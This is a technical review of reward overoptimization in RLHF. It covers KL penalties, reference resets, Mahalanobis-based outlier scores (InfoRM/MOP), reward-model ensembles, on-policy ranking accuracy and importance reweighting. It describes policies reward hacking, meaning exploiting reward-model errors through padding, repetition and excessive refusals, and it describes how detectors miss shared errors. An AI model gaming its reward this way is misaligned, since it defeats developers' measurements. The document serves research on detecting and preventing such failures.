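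Developers can choose a target divergence instead of guessing the coefficient β. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (2024) notes that they often adjust β during training to hold the divergence near this target, raising β when the divergence is too high and lowering it when the divergence is too low. The divergence is then roughly known in advance.

### Dropping the penalty or moving the reference

Many long runs on reasoning tasks no longer limit how far the policy moves from its starting point. Yu and colleagues removed the KL term from GRPO when they trained the open model Qwen2.5-32B to solve competition mathematics. They argue that a model learning to write long chains of reasoning has to move far from its initial distribution anyway. *UloRL* (2025), which trains models to produce very long outputs, follows them in removing the term.

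Yu and colleagues used a checker that compares the final answer with the correct one and gives a reward of +1 for a match and −1 otherwise. They chose this to avoid the exploitation of learned reward models. A checker doesn't become less accurate just because the reasoning before the answer is unfamiliar, so the main reason for limiting divergence in RLHF is much weaker here. Their decision to drop the divergence penalty is therefore poor evidence about what would happen if a policy moved equally far while optimizing a learned reward model.

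In *Scaling Up RL*, Liu, Diao and colleagues (2025) argue against dropping the KL penalty in their setting. They say removing it makes sense for a base model, but their starting model could already write coherent chains of reasoning. That model had 1.5 billion parameters and had been trained on outputs from DeepSeek's R1. The NVIDIA team trained it further with GRPO for about 16,000 GPU-hours on mathematics, code, science questions, puzzles and instruction following, again with rewards from checkers. The learning rate was 2 × 10⁻⁶, and the penalty coefficient β was only 0.0001.

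As training went on, even that small KL penalty could come to dominate the loss, and the policy updates shrank. Liu, Diao and colleagues therefore replaced the reference policy with a recent copy of the current one and restarted the optimizer. They did this several times over a sequence of eight runs, usually when validation scores fell or stopped improving. Sometimes the divergence had also jumped suddenly. They used the k3 estimator, so a few tokens that had become far less likely could account for part of such a jump.

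A reset returns the measured divergence to zero without moving the policy. After that, the policy's distance from the original model can't be read from the training log or recovered by adding up the logged values. Suppose three stages each end 4 nats from their own reference policy, so that d is 2 for each. In the small-change approximation, the final policy is 36 nats from the original if all three stages moved in the same direction, and 12 nats if they moved at right angles to each other. Finding the actual distance requires scoring the final policy's responses with the original model.

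In Zhang and Ba's method, the reference model is an exponential moving average of the policy, so it shifts a small fraction of the way towards the current policy at every step. If that fraction is 1 per cent and the gradient is steady, the average trails an unpenalized policy by about 100 steps' worth of movement. The divergence between them levels off while the policy keeps moving away from its starting point, so a flat divergence curve does not measure how far the policy has moved from that point. Combined with a new KL estimator, the method raised a 1.5-billion-parameter model's score on OlympiadBench, a set of hard mathematics problems, from 50.8 per cent under ordinary GRPO to 53.9 per cent.

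### Reinforcement learning compared with imitation

A policy trained without a KL penalty doesn't necessarily move far from where it started. In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) fine-tuned Qwen 2.5 3B-Instruct on mathematics, chemistry questions and tool use, using either supervised fine-tuning or GRPO with no KL penalty. GRPO's reward depended only on whether the answer was correct. At the same accuracy on the new task, GRPO had moved the model much less in KL divergence than supervised fine-tuning had.

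To find out why, they ran two more methods on the chemistry questions. One sampled answers from the current policy and trained only on the correct ones. The other trained on fixed pairs of good and bad answers from another source. The first stayed close to the original model, as GRPO did, and the second behaved like supervised fine-tuning. So the source of the training responses mattered more than whether the method learned from wrong answers.

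Shenfeld and colleagues argue that sampling from the current policy limits learning to responses the policy already finds reasonably likely. Among all policies that always pass a checker, the closest to the reference policy keeps the relative probabilities of the passing responses and drops the rest. Its divergence from the reference is log(1/p) nats, where p is the reference policy's pass rate, just as it is for sampling until a response reaches a threshold. That is 1.2 nats at a pass rate of 30 per cent and 3 nats at 5 per cent. They prove that policy-gradient training converges to the closest policy available, but the proof requires a convex family of policies, and the policies a neural network can represent do not form one. A real run will usually end further away, since learning one prompt changes the model's answers to others.

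An experiment with a small image classifier supports the view that the algorithm itself isn't what matters. The classifier had to classify handwritten digits as odd or even, and any digit of the right parity counted as correct, so Shenfeld and colleagues could compute the correct labelling closest to the original model. Supervised training on those labels preserved more of the classifier's earlier skill than reinforcement learning did.

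*On a few pitfalls in KL divergence gradient estimation for RL* (2025) reports training Llama 3 8B on mathematics problems, where the policy also seems to have stayed near its starting point. The reward was a string match with the correct answer. Penalties on the forward and the reverse KL gave similar curves of reward against per-response divergence. The paper suggests that the policy had moved so little that the two directions nearly agreed, as the quadratic approximation implies. A stronger penalty reached the same training reward at a lower divergence. The paper speculates that the choice of direction could matter in longer runs.

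### Forecasting a run

Published divergences from recent runs vary widely. *Closing the Loop* (2026) uses a reinforcement learning method called RLTT to train looped language models, which pass their input through the same layers repeatedly. In a successful run on GSM8K, a set of school math problems, average divergence grew from 0.013 over the first 20 optimizer steps to 0.084 over the last 20. A run on the harder MATH problems reached only 0.003. Four other runs, with a learning rate of 10⁻⁶, were still near 0.0002 after 94 to 421 steps. If these figures are averages per token, as training code often reports, the successful run would have ended with a divergence of about 17 nats on a 200-token answer, and those four runs with about 0.04 nats. If they are totals per response, the policy hardly moved even in the successful run.

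The learning rate alone would not have predicted this. Yu and colleagues also used a learning rate of 10⁻⁶, and their model went from almost no correct answers to 50 per cent on AIME 2024, a US mathematics competition. They made 16 gradient updates for every round of sampling and used a different model and algorithm, any of which could account for the difference. Divergence also depends on how sensitive the policy is to its parameters and how consistent its gradients are, neither of which appears in a list of training settings. Yu and colleagues and the NVIDIA team both used AdamW, which rescales each parameter's updates, so a formula for plain gradient steps gives the likely shape of the divergence curve but not its height.

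For an unpenalized run, a developer can estimate later divergence by plotting d against steps early in training and extending the line for as long as it stays straight. If d is 0.5 after 50 steps, for example, it should be about 2 after 200, which puts the policy about 4 nats away. *Closing the Loop* recommends a simpler use of early measurements, which is to treat a run as unlikely to improve the model if both the divergence and the gradient norm stay tiny.

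When training uses a penalty, a developer can compute σ²/(2β²) before it begins by estimating σ from the reference policy's responses. This value is a reasonable guide to where the divergence will settle in a strongly penalized run, provided that the rewards have no long upper tail and the penalty is on the reverse KL. It is almost useless for the runs with very small coefficients, because training ends before the divergence reaches that level. Extrapolation is also risky in runs as long as NVIDIA's, where the divergence could jump after changing little for a long time and each reset started a new curve.

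Most of the evidence comes from models that are small by current standards. Liu, Diao and colleagues publish the divergence curve for their 1.5-billion-parameter model, along with its entropy, response length and validation scores. In March 2025, Yu and colleagues complained that the reports on OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek's R1 had left out key training details. It is unclear whether the developers of today's leading models disclose how far reinforcement learning moves those models.

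## How can one tell that an output is unlike the reward model's training data?

KL divergence from the reference policy measures distance from the reward model's training data only if the reference policy generated that data. An output's probability under the models that did generate the data would be a more direct measure, but nobody can compute it for a public dataset that draws on twenty or more models. Researchers instead calculate out-of-distribution scores from visible features such as length, from the reward model's internal representation of the output, or from disagreement among several reward models.

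The prompt, as well as the response, can be unlike the reward model's training data. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025) note in their survey, *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models*, that reward models can become less accurate when the questions change in subject or difficulty, or when the reasoning changes in format. But a reward model may still score an unfamiliar output correctly, and an answer better than any in the training data would also be unfamiliar. An out-of-distribution score is therefore useful only to the extent that it correlates with reward error.

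### Length and other visible features

The simplest score compares a response's length L with the lengths of the training responses, which have mean m and standard deviation s:

z = (L − m) / s

If training responses average 200 tokens with a standard deviation of 80, a 600-token response has a z-score of 5. Developers can score refusals, repeated phrases or bullet points the same way.

Optimization shifts these features. In *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF*, Miao, Ding and colleagues (2025) tracked the average response length of Llama 2 7B during PPO. Training against an ordinary reward model produced substantially longer answers than training against one they had designed to ignore irrelevant features. In *Helping or Herding?*, Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) found that the direction of the shift depends on the task. Their summarization models wrote too little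 when rewarded for factual consistency and too much when rewarded for summary quality. Assistants trained for helpfulness overused formulaic answer formats.

Length is very easy to measure, but a score of this kind only covers features that somebody has thought to count. Measuring length would single out the padded answer D in the blue-sky example, but not an equally wrong answer of normal length.

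### Distance between hidden states

Before it produces a score, a reward model converts the prompt and response into a long vector of activations, h, called a hidden state. This vector reflects many features that nobody has listed. To use it, a developer runs a sample of familiar outputs through the reward model, averages their vectors to get μ, and measures how far a new output is from that average. One option is

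cosine distance = 1 − (h · μ) / (‖h‖ ‖μ‖)

which is 0 when the two vectors point in the same direction and 1 when they are at right angles. Cosine distance takes no account of how widely the familiar vectors vary. The Mahalanobis distance does, through their covariance matrix Σ:

D(h) = √[(h − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (h − μ)]

In one dimension, D is the absolute value of z. In several uncorrelated dimensions, D² is the sum of the squared z values. Suppose familiar vectors have a standard deviation of 10 in one direction and 0.1 in another. A move of one unit is a tenth of a standard deviation in the first direction and ten standard deviations in the second, though the Euclidean distance is the same for both.

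Both formulas summarize the familiar outputs by a single centre, which can mislead when those outputs form separate clusters. If half are short refusals and half are long explanations, the centre lies between the two groups, and an output that resembles neither could be closer to it than any output in either group.

### The Mahalanobis Outlier Probability

An ordinary reward model's hidden states mix features that predict preferences with many that don't. Miao and colleagues built InfoRM, a reward model that computes its reward only from a vector of 128 or 256 numbers. For each prompt and response, a language model outputs a mean and a standard deviation for each number in the vector. InfoRM draws each number from a normal distribution with that mean and standard deviation, and a small network converts the vector into a reward.

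Training minimizes the usual Bradley–Terry loss plus a charge for information. The charge is a coefficient β times the KL divergence of each bell curve from a standard one with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, which for a single number is

½(m² + s² − 1) − log s

A number in the compressed vector incurs no penalty if its mean is always 0 and its standard deviation always 1, but then it carries no information about the response. The model therefore keeps a feature only if it improves predictions of human preference enough to outweigh the penalty. This is an information bottleneck, and the space of the compressed vectors is InfoRM's latent space.

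The test for unusual outputs has four steps:

1. Pass responses from the supervised fine-tuned model through InfoRM and fit a multivariate Gaussian to their vectors, which gives μ and Σ.
2. Compute D² for each response from the optimized policy.
3. Compare D² with a chi-squared distribution that has as many degrees of freedom as the vector has dimensions. If the fine-tuned model's vectors really were Gaussian, their D² values would follow this distribution. The p-value is the probability of a D² at least as large as the one observed.
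4. Flag the response if p is below 0.01.

The Mahalanobis Outlier Probability (MOP) is the share of responses flagged. A policy identical to the fine-tuned model should have a MOP of about 1 per cent.

With 128 dimensions, the fine-tuned model's responses have an average D² of 128, and the threshold is about 168. This wide margin makes the test weak against a shift in a single direction. Suppose optimization only moves every response by three standard deviations in one direction. The average D² rises to just 137, and the test flags about 4 per cent of responses. A test on that direction alone, at the same significance level, would flag about two-thirds of them. A crude feature such as length can therefore be more sensitive than a general distance when a developer already knows what to look for.

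The 1 per cent baseline is also uncertain, because Miao and colleagues adjust the procedure in two ways. They first transform the vectors with a mapping that preserves local structure and makes the exploitative responses easier to separate. They also filter out vectors beyond a certain distance, so that the rest are closer to Gaussian. If the filter removes the fine-tuned model's most unusual responses before the fit, more than 1 per cent of its unfiltered responses will exceed the threshold. A developer can check the baseline by computing MOP on a fresh sample from the fine-tuned model.

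Miao and colleagues plotted MOP during PPO runs on four models of 7 to 8 billion parameters, from the Llama 2, Llama 3, Mistral and Qwen2.5 families. With an ordinary reward model, MOP was low early in training and then rose sharply. These runs also got worse in their later stages according to GPT-4 comparisons of the policy's answers with the fine-tuned model's. MOP stayed low when the policy trained against InfoRM.

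GPT-4 also labelled individual cases of reward hacking, in which a policy gains reward by exploiting the reward model's errors. On fifteen datasets, the responses labelled as hacked lay far from the fine-tuned model's cluster, while the policy's other responses mostly stayed within it. These comparisons are visual, and the main text does not give the fraction of hacked responses that the test flags at p below 0.01, or how many normal ones it flags by mistake.

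Detecting hacked responses depended on both the distance measure and the reward model. On Llama 2 7B, Euclidean distances for hacked and normal responses overlapped heavily, and cosine distances were close to zero for nearly all responses. Only the Mahalanobis distance separated the two groups. In the latent space of an ordinary reward model, outliers did not reliably correspond to hacked responses. A developer using MOP therefore has to train an InfoRM model as a monitor, even if the policy is optimized against a different reward model.

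In a more practical test, Miao and colleagues used MOP to decide when to stop a run against an ordinary reward model. The resulting policy beat one trained with a KL penalty in comparisons judged by GPT-4. They also subtracted a multiple of D from the reward during training, which improved the GPT-4 results further, especially on prompts about harmful requests. Once D is part of the objective, a low MOP mainly shows that the optimizer has reduced D, so it is no longer independent evidence that the responses are sound.

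### The baseline and the labels

MOP measures distance from the fine-tuned model's outputs, but the reward model's training pairs may have come from a different source. In the main experiments, Miao and colleagues fine-tuned their four models on ShareGPT, a public collection of chatbot conversations, but trained the reward models on the comparisons that Bai and colleagues had collected from Anthropic's models.

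Their theoretical argument for the distance shows why the baseline matters. Suppose that the reward is linear in the representation, so that r = θᵀh for some vector of weights θ. Comparisons provide information about θ only through the difference between the two vectors in each pair. Let P be the sum of (h_a − h_b)(h_a − h_b)ᵀ over the training pairs. P is large in directions where the paired responses differed a lot, and the data determine θ accurately there. If θ̂ is the fitted value, the other plausible values satisfy

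(θ − θ̂)ᵀ P (θ − θ̂) ≤ B

for some constant B. The lowest reward that any of them gives to an output h is

θ̂ᵀh − √B √(hᵀ P⁻¹ h)

The second term is the Mahalanobis distance of h from the origin, and it is an upper bound on how much the fitted reward could overestimate the reward of h. It is large when h has a large component in directions where the training pairs hardly differed.

Miao and colleagues get from this result to their own score by replacing P with the covariance of the fine-tuned model's outputs. They assume that both responses in every training pair are independent draws from the fine-tuned model. They argue that preference data typically comes from such a model, but their own main experiments do not satisfy the assumption. Whoever trains the reward model has the training pairs and could easily compute μ and Σ from them.

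The GPT-4 labels have a different limitation. GPT-4's instructions were to mark a response as hacked if it was severely repetitive, refused a harmless request out of excessive caution, or strayed far from the question. These are known symptoms of overoptimization, and Miao and colleagues cite earlier work in which GPT-4's labels agreed closely with human standards. But a fluent, relevant, wrong answer has none of these symptoms, even if the reward model badly overrates it. The labels can also agree with MOP simply because both are sensitive to long, repetitive text, in which case counting repeated sentences might work just as well.

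### Disagreement among reward models

Reward models trained on the same comparisons should give similar scores where the data settle the matter and may differ where they have to extrapolate. For k models with scores r₁ to r_k and mean score r̄, a common measure of disagreement is the standard deviation:

u = √[Σ (r_i − r̄)² / (k − 1)]

Bradley–Terry training does not give the reward models a common zero point, so they can appear to disagree about a prompt when only their zero points differ. Eisenstein and colleagues address this by adding a small penalty on (r(x, a) + r(x, b))² to the training loss, which pulls the two scores in each pair towards a sum of zero.

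In *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023) trained five reward models on the same data, varying only the data order and the random starting values of the final layer. A 7-billion-parameter gold model labeled the data. The responses in the training pairs came from the same fine-tuned model that PPO started from, so in this experiment, moving the policy away from the reference policy also moved its outputs away from the training data.

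The variance among the five reward models' scores almost tripled while PPO optimized their mean score. When Coste and colleagues flipped a quarter of the labels at random, the variance started much higher and grew by a factor of about 2.5. Disagreement rises with optimization but also depends on label noise, so a threshold chosen on one dataset may not suit another.

They also used the disagreement in the objective, optimizing either the lowest of the five scores or their mean minus a multiple of their variance. With the variance penalty and noisy labels, the variance grew by only about 20 per cent. Neither objective led to overoptimization in best-of-n with up to 12,500 samples. In PPO, both reduced it, and adding a KL penalty with a coefficient of 0.01 prevented it. With a single reward model, preventing it required a coefficient of 0.2, which lowered the gold reward considerably.

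These methods depend on the models making different mistakes. The table shows invented scores for the padded answer D, whose gold reward is −2. We assume that all five models correctly score the complete answer B, whose gold reward is 1.

| | Five scores for D | Mean | Lowest | Mean − 0.5 × variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One model overrates D | 3, −1, −2, −2, −3 | −1.0 | −3.0 | −3.2 |
| All models overrate D | 2.8, 2.9, 3.0, 3.1, 3.2 | 3.0 | 2.8 | 3.0 |

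All three rules rank D below B when only one of the five models overrates D. If all five overrate it, every rule ranks D above B, and the models disagree so little that the score wrongly appears reliable.

Eisenstein and colleagues studied how much reward models share their errors. They pretrained five T5 language models from scratch with different random seeds and fine-tuned each one five times on preference data, producing 25 reward models for each task and model size. The 25 models in each set were almost equally accurate on held-out comparisons. For the 770-million-parameter models on Reddit summaries, for example, accuracy averaged 69.3 per cent with a standard deviation of 0.7 percentage points.

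Optimization revealed differences between the reward models that the held-out comparisons had not. When one reward model chose the best of n responses, models from other pretraining runs scored its choices much lower than it did. Models from the same pretraining run gave those choices higher scores than models from other runs did, which suggests that they shared some of its errors. Using larger models did not close this gap. Two reward models from different pretraining runs disagreed on the best of 16 responses more than half the time.

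Reward models also disagreed more as reinforcement learning went on. Every 2,000 steps, Eisenstein and colleagues sampled five summaries per prompt and measured the rank correlation between pairs of reward models. The correlation fell most when the KL penalty was weak, and it was lower for pairs from different pretraining runs than for pairs that shared one. An ensemble whose members differ only in their fine-tuning, like that of Coste and colleagues, will therefore tend to understate how uncertain its scores are.

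Ensembles whose members had different pretraining seeds worked better than those whose members had different fine-tuning seeds, and both worked better than single models. But even the more varied ensembles missed some hacks, and the length and format problems described above persisted. In one example, all members gave a high score to a long reply that did not answer the user. Eisenstein and colleagues attribute such failures to errors that every member shares. They are more pessimistic about ensembles than Coste and colleagues, probably in part because they used human preference data rather than a gold model that could share the proxies' errors.

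Training several large models takes a lot of compute, and ensembles that need less share even more of their parameters. *Scalable Ensembling For Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation* (2024) reports that one model with three output layers led to about the same gold reward as three separate models. But the gold model belonged to the same OPT family as the proxies. According to the literature review in *UMM-RM* (2025), ensembles whose members have their own small sets of added weights resist reward hacking better than those whose members differ only in the output layer. This fits the view that the benefit of an ensemble comes from variety among its members.

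More recent results don't settle how best to combine the scores. Miao and colleagues ran PPO against ensembles as a comparison for InfoRM, again with GPT-4 as the judge. On helpfulness prompts, taking the lowest score was the strongest ensemble method for Llama 2 7B but the weakest for Mistral 7B, where the plain mean did best. These results concern the quality of the final policies, so they don't show whether disagreement within the ensemble identified the bad responses.

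Hidden-state distance and disagreement can also give opposite results. In *Pessimism's Paradox*, Sahoo, Chadha and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-14B with DPO at three strengths of the penalty for leaving the reference policy, then optimized each version against three reward models trained on UltraFeedback. From the weakest penalty to the strongest, the outputs' cosine distance from the centre of the reward models' training data fell from 0.175 to 0.163, while disagreement rose from 1.80 to 2.09. This can happen when most of the data lie away from the centre.

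Three conditions are too few to establish a trend, since three values fall in a given order one time in six by chance. Sahoo and colleagues also computed the distance before the final round of optimization and the disagreement during it, so the two figures may describe different outputs. The paper also doesn't establish which score was the better guide to reward error. Sahoo and colleagues define the gap as proxy minus true reward and find it mostly negative, which would mean the proxy underestimates performance, but they interpret it as overestimation.

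### Testing a score on later outputs

To validate an out-of-distribution score, researchers need to show that it predicts the gap between proxy and gold reward on outputs from later in training than those they used to tune it. They could save outputs throughout a run, record the proxy and gold reward of each, and put the two rewards on a common scale. They would use the early outputs to choose the layer, the baseline sample, the threshold and any other adjustable setting, then fix the score and test it on the later outputs. If they also tuned it on the later outputs, they could fit it to the failures it is supposed to reveal, some of which may appear only late in a run.

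Tests of an out-of-distribution score should compare outputs from the same checkpoint, preferably responses to the same prompt. A useful score would be higher for the responses that the reward model overrates most. A correlation across checkpoints would be weak evidence, because reward error rises during training and so correlates with anything else that rises, including most out-of-distribution scores and the step number.

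The score should also predict error better than response length or the proxy reward does. Optimization favours overrated responses, so a high proxy reward is itself a reason to suspect error. In InfoRM, the reward depends only on the compressed vector, so a reward far outside the usual range requires an unusual vector. Some of MOP's success could therefore come from flagging responses with extreme rewards.

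Miao and colleagues had no gold reward for their main experiments and relied on GPT-4 instead. Coste and colleagues had both gold reward and ensemble variance for their runs, which is nearly everything needed to test whether variance predicts error on individual outputs. They did not run that test, but they used the variance to explain why their penalty worked.

Using a gold model would reduce the human labelling needed for the test, and its labels would also give on-policy ranking accuracy. Some of the outputs from late in optimization still need human judgements, in case the gold model shares the proxy's errors. That sample has to include both low-scoring and high-scoring outputs, because an error shared by every reward model would produce no disagreement and so would appear only among outputs that seemed safe.

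## Does the reward model rank outputs less accurately as the policy moves?

An out-of-distribution score is at best an indirect sign of reward error. On-policy ranking accuracy measures one kind of error directly. Researchers sample pairs of responses from the current policy and count how often the reward model and the gold standard prefer the same one:

acc(π) = the probability that r(x, a) − r(x, b) and g(x, a) − g(x, b) have the same sign, when a and b are two samples from π for prompt x

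Here r is the proxy reward and g is the gold reward. Random guessing gives an accuracy of 50 per cent. Each checkpoint needs its own output pairs and gold labels. With 1,000 pairs, an accuracy of 65 per cent has a standard error of 1.5 percentage points, so a drop of two or three points between checkpoints could be due to chance.

Developers more often report accuracy on comparisons held back from the original dataset. Those responses never change, so the result stays the same however far the policy moves. In the blue-sky example, accuracy on the policy's own pairs, leaving out pairs of identical responses, depends heavily on the policy:

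| Policy | KL, nats | Accuracy on its own pairs | Mean gold reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | 0 | 97% | 0.09 |
| τ = 2 | 0.08 | 88% | 0.25 |
| τ = 1 | 0.39 | 64% | 0.22 |
| τ = 0.5 | 2.3 | 10% | −0.87 |

The reward model's ranking accuracy falls from the start of optimization, even while the policy is still improving. At τ = 2, accuracy is already nine points lower, but the correct rankings still help the policy more than the wrong ones hurt it.

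A fall in accuracy doesn't always mean that the reward model's errors have grown. Optimization removes the obviously bad responses, and the remaining pairs may be closer in quality and so harder to rank. Suppose the gold differences between paired responses follow a bell curve with standard deviation s_g, and the reward model's errors in those differences follow an independent one with standard deviation s_e. Then

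accuracy = ½ + arcsin(ρ) / 180°, where ρ = s_g / √(s_g² + s_e²)

If the standard deviation of the outputs' true quality, s_g, equals that of the reward model's errors, the reward model ranks 75 per cent of pairs correctly. If optimization halves s_g and leaves the errors unchanged, accuracy drops to 65 per cent because the outputs in each pair are closer in quality and harder to rank. Researchers can check whether the pairs were too hard by scoring them with a second reward model trained on newer data. If the second model ranks them well, they were not too hard.

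### Accuracy before optimization begins

Held-out accuracy can be misleading even at a KL divergence of zero. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* reports two accuracies for each of the five reward models trained on a mix of pairs from the initial policy and pairs from UltraFeedback. The initial policy was a 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model, and ArmoRM, a public reward model, supplied the gold labels.

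| Training prompts with pairs from the initial policy | Accuracy on the initial policy's pairs | Accuracy on UltraFeedback pairs |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 66.0% | 63.0% |
| 75% | 65.6% | 73.2% |
| 50% | 64.0% | 75.8% |
| 25% | 61.6% | 75.4% |
| 0% | 58.7% | 76.2% |

The reward model with the highest accuracy on UltraFeedback was the worst at ranking the policy's own responses, so a developer choosing by the last column would have picked it. Training policies with reward models of this kind worked poorly and tended to cause reward hacking. The table also suggests that mixing in some UltraFeedback pairs does little harm, since using them for a quarter of the prompts raised accuracy on UltraFeedback by ten points and lowered it on the policy's own pairs by less than half a point.

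### When unlimited data is not enough

The argument by Ackermann and colleagues that the reward model's error persists even with unlimited data fits in one line of mathematics. Write L_π(θ) for the average Bradley–Terry loss, on pairs from policy π, of a reward model with parameters θ. Unlimited pairs from the reference policy lead training to θ_ref, which minimizes the loss on that policy's pairs. The best parameters for the current policy are θ_π, which minimize L_π. By definition,

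L_π(θ_ref) ≥ L_π(θ_π)

and the two sides generally differ once the policy has moved. Statisticians know this as covariate shift under model misspecification, which Hidetoshi Shimodaira analysed in 2000.

For example, suppose an answer of L words has a gold reward proportional to L − L²/400, which rises up to 200 words and falls after that. Suppose also that the reward model can only learn a straight-line function of length. If the reference policy writes answers of 50 to 150 words, the longer answer is better in every pair, so training produces a line that slopes upwards and ranks every pair correctly. Once the policy writes 250 to 350 words, the longer answer is worse in every pair, and the same line ranks every pair wrongly. Training on more answers of 50 to 150 words would not correct this, because those pairs would also produce an upward slope.

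The argument has three premises: the reward model cannot represent the true preferences exactly, the policy has moved, and people judge a given pair the same way whichever policy produced it. The first premise would fail if the reward model could also learn a curve. The true parameters would then minimize the loss under both policies, and unlimited data would recover them, as long as the reference policy can produce everything the current policy can. Language models meet that condition in principle because they give every response some probability. But a response with a probability of one in a billion will almost certainly be missing from a real dataset, so a reward model flexible enough to represent the true preferences can still score it incorrectly.

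The inequality also doesn't establish that accuracy falls. It compares the losses of two reward models on the same policy. The old reward model could become more accurate than before if the policy moved towards easier pairs, and its loss can get worse without any pair changing order.

Ackermann and colleagues illustrate the argument with an artificial task in which a response is a point in a square. The gold reward has many peaks, and the initial policy is a bell curve around the centre. The reward model is a network with one hidden layer of four units, far too few to represent the peaks. It ranks the initial policy's points accurately, but its accuracy falls quickly as PPO moves the policy, while the gold reward rises and then declines. The example shows the mechanism, but they chose a network small enough to make it likely.

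### Reweighting the old comparisons

A developer could fix the mismatch by labelling new pairs from the current policy. Ackermann and colleagues propose a cheaper correction, which retrains the reward model on the old pairs but counts each one in proportion to how much likelier the current policy π is to produce it. The importance weight of a pair is the product of its two density ratios:

w(a, b) = [π(a | x) / π_ref(a | x)] × [π(b | x) / π_ref(b | x)]

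In the blue-sky example at τ = 0.5, a pair of B and D has a weight of 65 and a pair of A and C has a weight of 0.003. Retraining would therefore concentrate on the comparison the first reward model got wrong. In the two-dimensional task, Ackermann and colleagues used these weights unchanged, retrained after 200,000 samples, and came close to the best possible policy in three rounds.

They then tested the method on language models. The supervised policy generated 278,496 pairs of summaries of Reddit posts, and the gold model, a public 8-billion-parameter Skywork reward model, labelled them. They retrained the proxy after every 100,000 samples of PPO and counted how often the gold model preferred the policy's summary to the reference summary. For a 1-billion-parameter Pythia model, ordinary PPO won 62.9 per cent of comparisons and the reweighted method won 73.6 per cent, averaged over three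 random seeds. On the same task, reweighting raised the win rates of larger Pythia models and a Qwen model by 9 to 28 percentage points, with one seed each. The gains on a chatbot dataset were only about three points.

Ackermann and colleagues had to flatten the weights drastically. The divergence axis in the plots of gold reward runs to about 80 nats. A pair with a log-ratio of 50 has a raw weight of about 5 × 10²¹, so a handful of pairs could dominate the loss and leave an effective sample size (the number of equally weighted pairs that would be as informative) close to one. They raised the weights to the power 0.001, which turns 5 × 10²¹ into 1.05. This flattens the weights more than taking the geometric mean of the per-token density ratios would, although they suggest the two are roughly the same. Responses in their chatbot experiments have 106 tokens, so a pair has 212, and the geometric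 mean would need a power of about 0.005.

The main experiments also used a second correction that caps the raw weight at 10, which becomes 1.002 after flattening. A pair that the current policy has become much less likely to produce, with a log-ratio of −50, still gets a weight of 0.95. The extreme flattening is good evidence that the policies had moved very far from the data, but weights this close to 1 probably didn't change the reward model much.

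The ablations, which change one part of the method at a time, support that doubt. The method changes the KL penalty as well as the reward model, because at each round it starts measuring divergence from the latest policy instead of the original one. With Pythia 1B and one seed per row, the results were:

| Method | Win rate |
|---|---|
| PPO | 59.6% |
| PPO with the value network and optimizer reset | 60.0% |
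| PPO with the new KL reference | 67.5% |
| Full method, two rounds | 68.6% |
| Full method, three rounds | 71.7% |

Changing only the KL reference accounts for about 8 of the 12 points. The other 4 are no larger than the difference between single PPO runs, which scored 59.6 per cent here and 64.4 per cent in another of the paper's tables. Stronger weighting didn't clearly help either. Powers of 0.003, 0.01 and 0.03 gave win rates of 70.0, 74.3 and 72.2 per cent, compared with 74.3 per cent for 0.001.

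The ablation table has no row for a reward model retrained on the same pairs with equal weights. That comparison matters because switching to a fresh reward model might alone stop the policy from exploiting some of the old one's mistakes. Eisenstein and colleagues found that reward models from different fine-tuning runs make partly different errors. Ackermann and colleagues report ranking accuracy only for the two-dimensional task. For language models they report gold rewards and win rates, which don't measure whether the reweighted reward model ranked the later policy's summaries more accurately.

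### Accuracy during training

*D2PO* (2024) directly measures the accuracy of a fixed reward model on pairs of responses sampled from the current language model policy during training, leaving out pairs that the gold reward scores equally. Accuracy generally fell as training went on, especially on the Word Collector and Math tasks, and at some points it was about 50 per cent, no better than guessing which response was better.

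The *D2PO* method keeps updating the reward model during training, and the updated model avoided this loss of accuracy. That makes it less likely that the pairs had just become too similar to rank. Accuracy can also fall below 50 per cent, as it did in the blue-sky example, where it fell to 10 per cent.

*Calibrated Decision Rewards* (Agnihotri and Kapoor, 2026) reports an experiment on mathematics in which a related measure, the gap between reward and truth, stayed stable throughout training. The researchers built a judge from a 27-billion-parameter Qwen model to estimate the probability that a solution's final answer is correct, and used this probability as the reward while training a 1.7-billion-parameter model for 100 steps of GRPO. The judge had no access to the correct answers, but the training code logged them, so the researchers could check the reward on all 25,600 of the policy's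 solutions. The policy's accuracy on a standard test rose from 72.2 to 76.8 per cent, about the same as after training on the answer key.

The two researchers work for the company that built the judge, and they tested it under favourable conditions. The run was short, the judge was about fifteen times the size of the policy, and every question had a definite answer. When they trained only on problems that the initial policy mostly failed, the judge became overconfident, giving the policy's solutions an average probability of 0.28 of being correct when only 17 per cent were. Changing the prompts damaged the judge's estimates more than 100 steps of optimization had on the ordinary problems.

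### Prompt shift and policy shift

In their error bound for RLHF, Tang and colleagues separate the effect of new prompts from the effect of a changed policy. Let M be the mean squared error of the reward model on its training distribution. They show that the average reward error on the current policy's outputs is at most

C × √M

where C is the root mean square density ratio, averaged over the training distribution. The ratio compares how likely a prompt and response are now with how likely they were in the training data. Tang and colleagues then show that C is at most C_prompt × C_policy.

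C_prompt depends only on the two collections of prompts. If reinforcement learning uses a single type of prompt that made up a tenth of the labelled data, C_prompt is √10, or about 3.2. It has that value before the first update and keeps it as long as the prompts stay the same. C_policy depends on how far the current policy is from the policies that generated the labelled responses, so it changes with optimization. Tang and colleagues use its value for the prompt where it is largest.

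For the blue-sky policy at τ = 0.5, √M is 0.5 and C is 5.98, so the bound is 2.99, while the actual proxy–gold gap is 2.98. The bound is almost exact because all the reward error is in D, the response whose probability has risen the most. The bound is looser at τ = 2, where it is 0.55 and the gap is 0.19.

The same formula explains how a reward model can rank outputs accurately on its training distribution and still lead to a bad policy. If the reference policy produced D only once in a million responses, √M would be 0.005, and the reward model would correctly rank more than 99.999 per cent of the reference policy's pairs. With a weak enough penalty (τ = 0.1), the best policy under the proxy would still produce D almost every time. According to Ackermann and colleagues, *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions* (Fluri, Lang and colleagues, 2025) shows that under distribution shift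 a reward model with a small training error can lead to a policy with large regret, meaning that its gold reward is far below the best achievable.

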